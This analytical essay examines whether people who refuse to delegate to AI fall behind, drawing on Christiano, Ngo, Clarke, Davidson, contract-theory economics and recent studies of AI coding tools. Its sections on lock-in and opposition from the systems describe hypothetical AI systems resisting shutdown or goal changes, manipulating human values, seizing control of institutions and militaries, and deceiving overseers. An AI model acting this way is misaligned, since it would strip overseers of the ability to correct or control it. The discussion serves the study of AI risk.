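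Modest rents can produce the result Christiano fears. Suppose an owner entrusts 100 units of wealth to AI managers who earn 10 percent a year on it. They keep a tenth of each year's gain and invest it at the same 10 percent, and neither side spends anything. The owner's wealth then grows at 9 percent a year, and after about 76 years the managers have as much as the owner, so each side owns half of the total. By then the owner has done very well, as Hanson would expect, and is about 700 times as rich as at the start. An owner who refused to delegate and earned 5 percent by his own judgment would be about 41 times as rich.

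If competition among managers cut their rent from a tenth of the gains to a hundredth, they would need about 760 years to catch up in this example, which is why Carlier and Davidson call the level of rents a crucial consideration. Complicated tasks that are hard to monitor tend to raise rents, while the ease of copying AI systems should increase competition and lower them. An AI system must also be able to keep what it earns, which is difficult if its operator switches it off after each job or takes the proceeds.

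In the comments under Carlier and Davidson's post, Wei Dai asked why competition wouldn't remove the rents altogether. They changed their claim that agents *will* get some rents to *could*, but maintained that rents disappear only under something close to perfect competition. A more recent paper, *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026), suggests that monitoring AI agents will be difficult. It lists practical obstacles to observing language-model agents fully, including the limited amount of text they can process at once, and cites evidence that some such agents deceive the people overseeing them. Economists expect rents under these conditions, but the conditions don't indicate how large the rents would be.

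Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the economists' findings carry over to AI. After a long search, and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so economists have hardly modeled the case of the child monarch. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He had said that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents. He added that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. Hanson is right about where the burden lies, but two papers on the relevant case offer little reassurance.

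Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI from doing the same. Carlier and Davidson thought this problem less serious than it sounds, because people who couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems would quickly notice and stop using them. A commenter doubted that they would. Carlier and Davidson's reply also assumes that people can stop without losing too much, but Christiano says there may be no nice way to opt out.

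### Dantzig's diet

In late 2019 a LessWrong user writing as grue_slinky argued that people generally find out where a new tool fails and stop relying on it there. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to problems that can be written as linear equations and inequalities. He used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate a sensible diet. According to grue_slinky, people in the computer age learned the limits of computers in much the same way, and didn't stop valuing love or justice because computers couldn't calculate them.

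The assumption in dispute is that people can't withdraw once they see that a proxy has failed. Dantzig could withdraw easily because the diet, which included vinegar, was obviously absurd, he read it before eating anything, and no rival was gaining on him by following it. Clarke's police chief has none of these advantages.

Two replies to grue_slinky expand on these differences. One commenter thought that Part I applies only when AI runs a very large fraction of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, and that history offers hardly any precedent for this. Another pointed out that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore, so exploring its limits carried almost no risk. The systems in Part I act with some autonomy and can do harm before anyone notices. Both replies are fair, but the one about scale makes the claim very hard to check. If nothing short of 90 percent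 counts as a test, people would find out only when changing course had become extremely difficult.

Carlier and Davidson report a broader version of the historical point, made by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the Industrial Revolution, people seem to have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder, while life has kept getting better. This is evidence against a prediction that people will become poorer, but we can learn little from it about their share of influence.

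grue_slinky also saw no sign of Part I unfolding by the end of the 2010s. Commenters suggested social media as a sign, and one cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has blamed recommendation algorithms for changing users' opinions so as to make them easier to predict. Christiano doesn't make use of this example. In the exchange with Ngo he said that Facebook's newsfeed steers the future toward political polarization in about the sense that a toaster steers it toward toast, because polarization is a side effect of the feed and nothing in it selects posts for that result. That leaves the defenders without their best contemporary case, at least on Christiano's understanding of the story.

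### A few people could agree to stop

Tom Davidson returned to these questions in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He asks how strong competition is compared with people's reasons for not losing control. He doesn't see how competition would lead the heads of a few leading states and AI companies to give up their own power, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and then agree to stop it. Governments can regulate companies, only a few companies and states are in the lead, and AI might help them make and keep agreements.

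Davidson disputes the assumption that refusers can't act together. He says the rivals are probably playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the payoffs in the table for the two rival states were yearly. A state that broke an agreement to refuse would get 60 instead of 50 in the first year. If the other state then delegated too, it would get 35 instead of 50 in every later year. The state gains nothing overall by breaking the agreement as long as it gives each year at least 40 percent of the weight it gives the year before. This calculation fails if the first year of delegating alone gives a state a permanent lead, because the other state could no longer punish it. Fast growth makes such a lead more likely.

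Davidson also questions whether competition rewards people for giving up ownership. He could compete, he writes, by letting his AIs make him as much money as possible "with 0 oversight". This replies to the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that companies with strict human oversight fall behind, but he would be delegating completely and trusting the system to hand over the money. He says repeatedly that his doubts assume people have solved alignment, and that he is much more sympathetic to the worry if they haven't. His objection is therefore strong against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect trouble even with aligned AI, but weak against Christiano's essay, which is about what happens when alignment fails.

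He adds that people can leave much of the work until later. A gradual loss of control gives them time to understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of powerful AI, whereas a sudden takeover may not.

Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own view, and refusers do badly in it. About twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and anyone who deploys slightly misaligned AI gains a large advantage. Most people come to believe this is fine because they like to think well of what they are doing, and they choose AI that doesn't tell them otherwise. Those who see the problem object to all of it, so they use AI less and found fewer AI companies. Some of them invest, but to keep their share they have to use misaligned AI too, and they become "a shrinking minority". Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

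In Davidson's scenario, people fall behind because they find the profitable activity distasteful and stay out of it, without any rival having to attack them or put them out of business. Christiano had listed scruples among the ways people might lose influence, but guessed that they wouldn't matter much. Davidson's scenario gives a reason to think they might, since such scruples affect whole careers as well as particular transactions.

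The replies to Davidson deal mostly with the few powerful people he was counting on to stop the race. Kulveit argued that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than he controls it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly, and that Charles I was executed. Another of the paper's authors thought that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, because someone who wants influence in the long run must first avoid losing it in the short run. This argument applies the refusal claim to the leaders themselves.

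### Whether Ngo has moved

Ngo has changed his view of how strong market pressure is, but much less his view of who prevails in the end. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that people who reason in economic terms overlook how efficiency affects autonomy, roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans when others are hostile. For example, someone who runs a community center in a building they own may need very little income. Under a tax on land value, they would owe as much as a business on the same site, and might have to move or close. In 2021, Ngo had pointed to the slack that protects institutions, and here he describes a tax that would remove it.

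Ngo's view of the rivalry with China has changed too. In 2021 he wrote that the United States didn't seem very concerned about falling behind. He now writes that free trade moved much of its manufacturing to rival countries, and that even most of its military supply chains depend on Chinese production. He still doesn't draw Christiano's conclusion. In this example the United States took the efficient course and lost ground, while China kept and increased its autonomy. This suggests that an actor can gain power by turning down an efficient arrangement, at least if it turns down the right one.

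Ngo also holds that society is shaped disproportionately by people and groups who can insulate themselves from commercial pressure, such as churches, universities and the Amish. He thinks corporations make poor cultural leaders because really new ideas are hard to justify financially. This continues his 2021 argument that the most valuable work is hard to measure. He names Christiano among the influential people who often use economic abstractions to forecast the future of AI, but does not list the refusal claim as an example. He also credits such thinkers with some notable forecasting successes. He suggests that economic factors may matter more in the short term and power struggles in the long term, especially once AI can wield political power. In a comment under the post, he says that Christiano read a draft and commented on several points.

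Ngo values insulated groups mostly as examples that others can learn from, and the Amish can be a good example while controlling very little. Ngo would protect such groups with strong property rights, which let them keep their land without earning a steady income from it. Their security would then depend on the people who own nearly everything else continuing to respect those rights.

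## The view that the story does not depend on refusal being costly

The disagreements so far have mostly been about how much people lose by refusing. On another view, this matters less than it seems, because few people would refuse even if they would lose little by it, and once they had delegated they couldn't take their decisions back. Two of Christiano's remarks point this way. In 2021 he told Ngo that he disagreed with him about competition but that it "doesn't seem like a central point". In a later comment he wrote that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in, meaning that nobody can reverse it. An AI system seeks power in this sense if it tries to gain or keep control because control helps it achieve some other goal.

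Neither remark implies that refusing to delegate has little downside. In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano still held that organizations with measurable goals outcompete the rest, and denied only that competition had to get fiercer. Anyone who drops the claim that refusing is a disadvantage has to explain why people got into the situation as well as why they can't get out, and power-seeking AI would explain only the second.

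The four mechanisms that Clarke describes alongside the collective action problem offer the most material for such an explanation.

### Why people might not turn back

People who profit from AI that pursues proxies have a reason to fight restrictions on it. Clarke imagines a powerful chief executive who uses AI to maximize profit and wards off regulators with lobbying and political donations. He writes that Facebook knew its handling of user data and the spread of viral misinformation had led to problems in the 2016 presidential election, yet spent $17 million lobbying the American government when regulators proposed new rules in 2019. He also says five oil companies spent €251 million from 2010 on lobbying to weaken the European Union's climate laws. That is about €5 million a year per company, which a large firm can afford without being far ahead of its rivals. But Clarke doesn't say how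 much the lobbying weakened the laws.

This mechanism, regulatory capture, is also partly a different problem from the one Christiano described. A chief executive who blocks a rule because it would cost him money is getting what he wants, and AI that did exactly what he wanted would only make him better at blocking such rules.

People may also fail to turn back because they can't agree that anything is wrong. Christiano predicted this disagreement, and Clarke explains why it might favor those who want to carry on. They can point to rising incomes, better health statistics and a growing sense of security, because AI systems are working to improve these figures. Their opponents may have only a vague feeling that the world isn't as good as it could be. Clarke compares this to the argument over whether capitalism is good in the long run. He adds that AI-generated misinformation could prevent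 agreement without convincing anyone of a falsehood, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem.

His New Zealand example fits this view too. Early contact between Māori and the British was mostly peaceful, and trade made Māori richer at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. A chief with nothing to fear from his neighbors could still have had good reasons to sign.

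How long the uncertainty lasts depends partly on whether people can find out how AI systems make decisions. In the comments under Clarke's post, Shah argued that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people with AI one by one shouldn't make society much harder to understand. A commenter called Ofer replied that it's easier to learn why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, especially since one can ask the editor. Clarke doubted that AI would replace people one by one, because an institution run by AI wouldn't need junior jobs in which people learn the work, and competition might push institutions toward a less intelligible arrangement if it worked better. An institution that kept the more intelligible arrangement would then fall behind, so refusing would again be a disadvantage.

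### Dependence on AI

Clarke's fourth mechanism is dependency. He asks what people would do if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. He expects some to study changes to the grid and others to try to discredit the research, but he thinks people are unlikely to give electricity up. Doing so would destabilize society, even if society survived, and make conflict more likely. He thinks AI could be harder to give up than earlier technologies. Farming and industry still needed people at most stages of production, but in the world of Part I the economy can run without most people.

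The loss of skills adds to this dependence, even if nobody is competing. Suppose a police force hands its investigations to AI and stops hiring detectives, and 5 percent of those remaining leave each year. Of 100 detectives, 60 are left after ten years and 36 after twenty. The force could have reversed its decision in an afternoon at the start, but if a good detective takes eight years to train, reversing it now takes about that long.

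But people can depend on a technology and still fix its faults. A country that can't do without electricity can replace its coal plants. A commenter made this point about AI in the discussion that prompted Christiano's remark about power-seeking. YouTube first built its recommendation system to maximize clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback. Christiano argued in 2019 that repairs like this eventually stop working, because the new target is also easy to measure. Dependency therefore locks people into a bad situation only if they can't repair the AI, which in Christiano's story means they have failed to solve alignment.

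### Opposition from the systems

Christiano wrote in 2019 that AI systems would eventually oppose large-scale repairs, but he didn't explain how. Clarke suggests two ways. The systems may do their jobs so well, by every published measure, that people don't notice anything wrong, and they may later become able to manipulate what people value. They may also directly resist being switched off or having their goals changed. For example, if a system's task is to keep the public's reported sense of security high, and switching it off would lower that figure, resisting would help it do its task.

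How much a system can resist depends on how broadly it plans. Clarke considers a police system that minimizes complaints before the end of each day. It has no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince people that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could distract the public with other issues, cut funding for research on AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

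Ngo expected millions of optimizers with simple goals to mostly cancel one another out rather than all push the same way. This is a good objection to the idea that the systems would resist every reform, since a new rule for police software would hardly affect systems that sell shoes. It is a weaker objection when the proposal is to switch off AI in general, which would interfere with nearly all of their goals at once.

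Christiano described this problem on AXRP in 2021. He asked Filan, the host, to imagine 10 billion people living with 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If people learned one day that things were going badly, the problem might be much worse than employees embezzling a little money. The systems might already have seized the machinery that people would need to reassign the work. He also expected that, unless people were very careful, AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

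Christiano didn't think war was the most likely result, because he expected people to make little effort to push back. They would understand less and less of what was happening, like a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect and who can't work out whom to hold accountable. He told Ngo that this slow decline might still end abruptly, unless people were too disorganized to fight.

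The AI systems could stop people from taking work back even if no rival were gaining on those people. But Christiano also says people couldn't take work back because they would have no equally efficient alternative. That reason is the claim that refusing to delegate means losing, applied to people who have already delegated.

### Which mechanisms matter most

Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, thought dependency and opposition captured his reasons for expecting lock-in. He considered collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity less important but still relevant. He didn't argue for this ranking, but there is a plausible case for it. Lobbying and disputes over statistics can delay a reform for decades, but the reformers may still win. They have much less chance if nobody remembers how to do the work or if the AI systems can stop them.

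Clarke's view is close to Shah's, although he is inconsistent about dependency. In his summary he says that dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. But in discussing opposition he suggests that the other four mechanisms, dependency included, might only delay a repair and make it harder. The commenter who mentioned YouTube agreed with this second position, arguing that collective action problems and ambiguity have no clear reason to get much worse over hundreds of years, so they can't by themselves cause a permanent loss. Christiano largely conceded this argument when he replied that power-seeking is the main cause of lock-in.

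### A country with no rivals

We can test how much of the story depends on refusal being a disadvantage by imagining an island with no trade, no enemies and a single government that provides every service, so that nobody can lose ground to a competitor. The government might still hand police work to AI because it is cheaper and the crime figures improve. Officials whose budgets depend on the system would then defend it, citizens would disagree about whether they were safer, and detectives would retire without being replaced. If the system planned broadly enough, it might resist being switched off. The island could therefore reach the world of Part I without any competition.

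But the government would have to miss the danger, or not care enough about it. If it understood what would follow, it could keep its detectives and lose only the savings. The refusal claim is in Christiano's story to explain why people who see the danger might delegate anyway, and the four mechanisms explain this much less well. Regulatory capture gives those who profit from AI a motive, but they would still need the means to prevail over everyone else. Ambiguity can explain delegation only by people who don't clearly see the danger. Dependency and opposition take effect only once AI is doing much of the work, so they can't explain the original choice to delegate.

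Dependency also requires nearly everyone to have delegated, because otherwise those who lost a skill could get it back from those who kept it. A police force that has lost its detectives, for example, can hire some from a neighboring city. If nearly everyone has delegated, either those who refused must have been losing ground or delegating must have looked good to almost everybody. The second can happen, as it did when many households wanted electric light without fearing that they would fall behind their neighbors. But it is less plausible for AI systems that many people already distrust.

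The most dangerous kind of opposition requires AI that can plan over long periods. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that people will build such systems because long-range planning brings economic, political and military advantages. She called the result a tragedy of the commons, because the systems benefit those who deploy them in the short term but destroy everything people value in the long term. Her argument explains why AI would become able to resist, but it assumes that people are pursuing advantage, which this view was meant to avoid assuming. People might also build long-range planners for other reasons, such as curing diseases, but a worried government could then hold back more easily.

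AI systems that resist a change of course can also harm people who never delegated to them. Systems that run one country's army may stop its citizens from changing course, whatever other countries do. But to impose their goals on a country that still has human officers, they would have to be stronger than that country. Unless their army was stronger from the start, the country that refused to delegate must have fallen behind militarily, as Christiano said it would.

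### What is left without the refusal claim

What Christiano's 2019 conclusion loses without the refusal claim depends on whether AI systems seek power.

| | AI systems seek power | AI systems don't seek power |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing is costly** | People who see the danger delegate anyway and can't reverse it | Refusers lose influence, and people can reverse this only by acting together |
| **Refusing is cheap** | Societies that miss the danger may lose control, and others can stay out unless AI systems conquer them | People use AI badly on hard-to-measure problems but can change course |

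Christiano's argument that people can get richer while losing influence still holds if AI systems seek power or if refusing to delegate to AI puts people at a serious disadvantage. If neither is true, little of the catastrophe he describes remains. In the comment about power-seeking, Christiano wrote that difficulty with hard-to-measure goals might also keep people from using AI to improve things like government. He called this a missed opportunity but didn't consider it an existential risk in itself.

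If AI systems do seek power but refusing to delegate does little to weaken a state, Christiano's prediction that human values will end up as a weak force would not hold everywhere. Human values would still be strong in part of the world if several large states had kept human judgment and their share of resources. A commenter under the 2019 essay imagined AI systems controlling the United States and China while Japan's AI and army stayed under human control. Japan is safe in this example because it solved alignment in time, but a state that refused to delegate could also remain under human control if refusing did little to weaken it.

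The remedies also differ, because a worried government that loses little by refusing can keep its detectives and medical schools and pay for independent surveys without waiting for others to do the same. It can also learn from other countries' mistakes. Clarke was unsure whether fast progress would help people respond to such mistakes, since sudden harm is easier to notice but leaves less time to act. On balance he thought it was perhaps worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. A government that has kept the ability to refuse has less to repair when it notices the harm.

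Refusing to delegate may become harder over time, even if it is easy now. The police force in the example could easily go back to human detectives in its first year of using AI, but not in its twentieth. It could keep that option open by training detectives it doesn't currently need, but their salaries would be a cost of refusing, and a force under pressure to save money might not pay them.

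## Whether meeting a measured target brings success

Ngo doubts the first step in the claim that refusers lose, which is that a better score brings more resources. Delegating helps an organization compete only if the people who supply its money or votes reward what its AI systems are good at. An insurer that settles claims twice as fast gains little if its customers leave over the claims it settled badly. Its gain depends on how much the measured target leaves out that customers value, and on whether customers find out.

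### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists studied this problem inside firms long before machine learning. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay fixed wages when they could measure part of what their workers do and pay for that. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks that compete for the worker's attention. Suppose a school pays teachers a bonus for their pupils' test scores, and the tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers can then earn more by spending less time on curiosity and more on test material. Scores rise, partly at the expense of something else the school wanted.

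They prove a stronger result with the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides his effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and being careful and helpful, which she can't. He finds effort equally hard on either task, and up to a point he is content to work without extra pay. A job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner.

If she offers a bonus for punctuality, he earns more from an hour of hurrying than from an hour of being careful, and hurrying is no more tiring. He therefore spends all his time hurrying, and the job is worthless. If she penalizes punctuality, he neglects it completely and works less overall. If she pays a fixed fee, he doesn't mind how he divides his time and will follow her wishes. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if she can measure punctuality perfectly and he doesn't mind an uncertain income.

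The result is this extreme because hurrying and taking care draw on exactly the same effort. In the more general teaching case, the school should pay a bonus for test scores only if B₁ − sB₂ is positive, where B₁ is the value to the school of a little more basic teaching, B₂ is the value of a little more of the other kind, and s is how much of the other kind a teacher drops for each extra unit of basic teaching. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and teachers drop half a unit, B₁ − sB₂ is 1 and the school should pay a bonus. If they drop a whole unit, it is −1 and the school should not.

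So even an employer with no scruples may have good reason not to push a measurable target hard. In fast food, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their restaurant's sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and will look after it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it.

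In the model, a fixed fee works because the contractor does some careful work without a reward for it. If developers selected an AI system purely for its score, nothing in that process favored care that the score doesn't measure, so its operator can't get careful work just by removing the bonus. This strengthens the case for keeping a person in jobs where care matters most.

The other change weakens that case. The homeowner lives in the house and gets the full benefit of the contractor's care, but a firm that builds houses for strangers benefits only to the extent that buyers will pay for that care. If buyers can't see it, the firm has little financial reason to provide it.

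Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and reward the first more strongly for results. A firm could do the same with AI by delegating the measurable work and giving the rest to people, but only if it can separate the tasks.

### What buyers notice

Suppose two firms charge the same price. One delegates to AI and delivers 10 units of quality that buyers can measure and 2 that they can't. The other relies on careful people and delivers 6 measurable units and 7 unmeasurable ones. Buyers count all the measurable quality but notice only a fraction d of the rest, so they value the first firm's product at 10 + 2d and the second firm's at 6 + 7d. The delegating firm wins if d is below 0.8.

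| Fraction of unmeasured quality that buyers notice (d) | Delegating firm | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 |

The careful firm makes the better product, with 13 units of quality against 12, but it loses unless buyers notice more than four fifths of the quality they can't measure. That threshold is the delegating firm's lead in measured quality (4) divided by its deficit in unmeasured quality (5). If the delegating firm's lead were 1 instead of 4, the careful firm would win if buyers noticed more than a fifth.

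Pushing harder on the measured target raises the threshold. If the delegating firm converts its last 2 units of unmeasured quality into measured quality, it delivers 12 units of measured quality and none of unmeasured quality, and wins whenever d is below about 0.86. Its product is no better than before, but buyers now have to be more observant for it to lose.

A lower price can also decide the outcome. If delegating lets a firm cut its price by more than the value of one unit, it wins even if buyers notice everything. Those buyers get a better deal, so the careful firm loses because its production costs more, not because a proxy misled them.

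The example assumes all buyers are equally observant, which understates the careful firm's chances. If half of them notice everything and half notice nothing, the average d is 0.5, but the observant half buy from the careful firm, so it keeps half the market. It would have lost the whole market if every buyer had noticed half. A firm that refuses to delegate may therefore keep a large share if some customers know what they are buying.

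Buyers are least likely to notice poor quality when they can't judge a service even after paying for it. A financial adviser's client sees the return on his savings but not what better advice would have earned. The family of someone in a care home sees a clean room and a cheerful weekly report, but not how the staff treat her at night. A company that buys security software may go years without a break-in, either because the software is good or because it hasn't faced a serious attack. Poor quality is much easier to notice in a restaurant meal or a video game.

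Education has a similar difficulty. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that schools are supposed to produce informed citizens and satisfying lives, but these take decades to appear, so people judge schools by grades and graduation rates, which track those results poorly. A school that raised its grades by neglecting everything else could look successful for decades.

Late discovery has much the same effect as partial attention. Suppose buyers notice none of the unmeasured quality for T years and all of it from then on. The delegating firm leads by 4 units a year at first and trails by 1 unit a year afterwards. If yearly profit is proportional to the size of the lead and investors discount future profit at a rate r, the delegating firm is the better investment whenever 1/(1 + r)ᵀ, which takes the place of d, is less than 0.8. At a rate of 10 percent, this happens if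 buyers take more than about 2.3 years to notice, and at 3 percent, more than about 7.5 years.

This assumes that the careful firm is still in business when buyers change their minds. If it closes in the second year, disappointed buyers have no careful firm to switch to. It also assumes that the delegating firm loses only customers, but lawsuits and a ruined reputation could make its early success much less profitable.

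Someone who meets a bad target can do well as long as the payer looks only at the target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of colonial Hanoi, where officials in 1902 paid a bounty for every rat tail. Residents brought in thousands, but people soon saw tailless rats running through the city, and some residents began breeding rats for their tails. This earned them money until officials ended the scheme. The breeders then released their worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

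John and colleagues argue that a rewarded proxy drifts from its goal only if nothing counteracts the pressure on it. They suggest that when a proxy keeps failing, the opposing pressures may be slack. Ngo expected slack to protect organizations that refuse to chase targets. But slack can also protect organizations that chase bad targets, because nobody forces them to notice what they have lost.

### Much more code, a few more releases

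Software is a good place to look for the gap between a measured target and what buyers want, because programmers have delegated a great deal of work to AI and leave detailed records of what they produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because current developers who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately.

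The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own. After adopting all three, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but they contributed to only about 50 percent more projects and published only about 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

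The gain shrinks at each step. Interactive agents alone raised the number of lines of code by 741 percent, commits by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people's limited capacity to do the remaining work, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their estimates suggest that neither can easily replace the other. If human effort stays the same and the previous stage produces x times as much, the best fit to their data gives the next stage an output of

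(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times the original. If x is 3, output rises by about 53 percent. However large x becomes, it can't rise by more than about 59 percent. After five such stages, from lines of code to releases, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of releases by less than 10 percent.

Agents have done better than this because they also take over some of the later stages. While people remain the bottleneck, a firm that hands its coding to AI gains only a modest lead over one that doesn't. But the bottleneck also gives the first firm a strong reason to delegate reviewing and decisions about what to publish, where human judgment counts most.

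The tools' effect on releases is less certain than their effect on code. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and Demirer and colleagues could estimate the effect on releases only for developers who had published releases before. Among the interactive agents they tested separately, only users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, clearly published more releases, by about 29 percent. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, also made 23 percent more commits in the long run, so some of the rise in commits among AI users may reflect how busy people are when they take up any new tool.

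A developer would make money at the next step, when people use what it releases. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Demirer and colleagues used counts of ratings or downloads to measure total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, and found no rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have too little time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study also covers a short period and leaves out software that businesses buy or build for themselves.

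On this evidence, writing far more code hasn't brought developers as a group more users. The app store figures don't separate apps made with AI from the rest, so we can't tell from them whether developers who refuse AI lose users to those who adopt it. Total use could stay flat while the new apps took users away from developers who worked by hand. Demirer and colleagues also have no revenue data, so their result is stronger evidence against a boom in useful software than against the claim that developers who refuse AI lose market share.

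### A company that met its target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because other things also changed in those months, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to adjust for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI use raised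 output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of roughly 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically firm, although the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found few. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But they caution that these findings don't show how much the added code was worth.

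Reviewing suffered most. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers went from checking about 19 percent of pull requests to checking about 84 percent. The company first delegated the writing of code and then much of the checking, like the city in the earlier police example that buys a second AI system to audit the first.

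The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that these figures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that the merge rate is a weaker sign of quality once review has become lenient.

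The company set the target itself, and its customers weren't paying for pull requests. He and his colleagues don't report sales or profits, but they do report that spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company had put no limit on what developers could spend on AI and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. Among its older projects, the gain was about 12 percent and not statistically significant. A rival that had refused AI for its older products might have lost very little.

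If the code has hidden faults, they will probably appear as technical debt, shortcuts that make a program slower and more expensive to change later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work in which projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up in the short term but built up more of this debt. This is the case of delayed discovery, except that the firm itself finds out late. The debt should matter more to a company that expects to maintain its product for twenty years than to one that plans to sell itself in two.

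### When the measured gain is uncertain

The studies so far count output. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure time saved (METR 2026). Its results show that a firm can misjudge even the part of the work that looks easy to measure. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The programmers' estimates of how much AI sped them up were unreliable.

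A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Newly recruited developers were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR called its data unreliable, because some people would no longer take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than its estimate.

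These trials measured hours, so they can't show whether the programmers' employers or users were better off. Some developers told METR that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. For firms that refuse to use AI, programmers' reluctance to work without it may matter more. An employer who bans these tools might lose good programmers to rivals, whether or not the tools make programmers faster, and comparisons of output would not show that loss.

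### Firms that took work back

A few companies have publicly reversed decisions to delegate customer service, where customers experience the results directly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer chats, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents, and that its satisfaction scores matched those of human staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. That year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after it introduced an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union said the number of calls had been rising, not falling.

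Klarna's case looks like the worked example, since its satisfaction scores hadn't shown the problem that its management later acted on. The bank's case looks more like a misjudgment of how much work the system could take over. Both companies noticed their mistake within a couple of years and could still hire people who knew how to do the job. Neither reversal shows that customers had left or that a rival with human staff had gained from the mistake.

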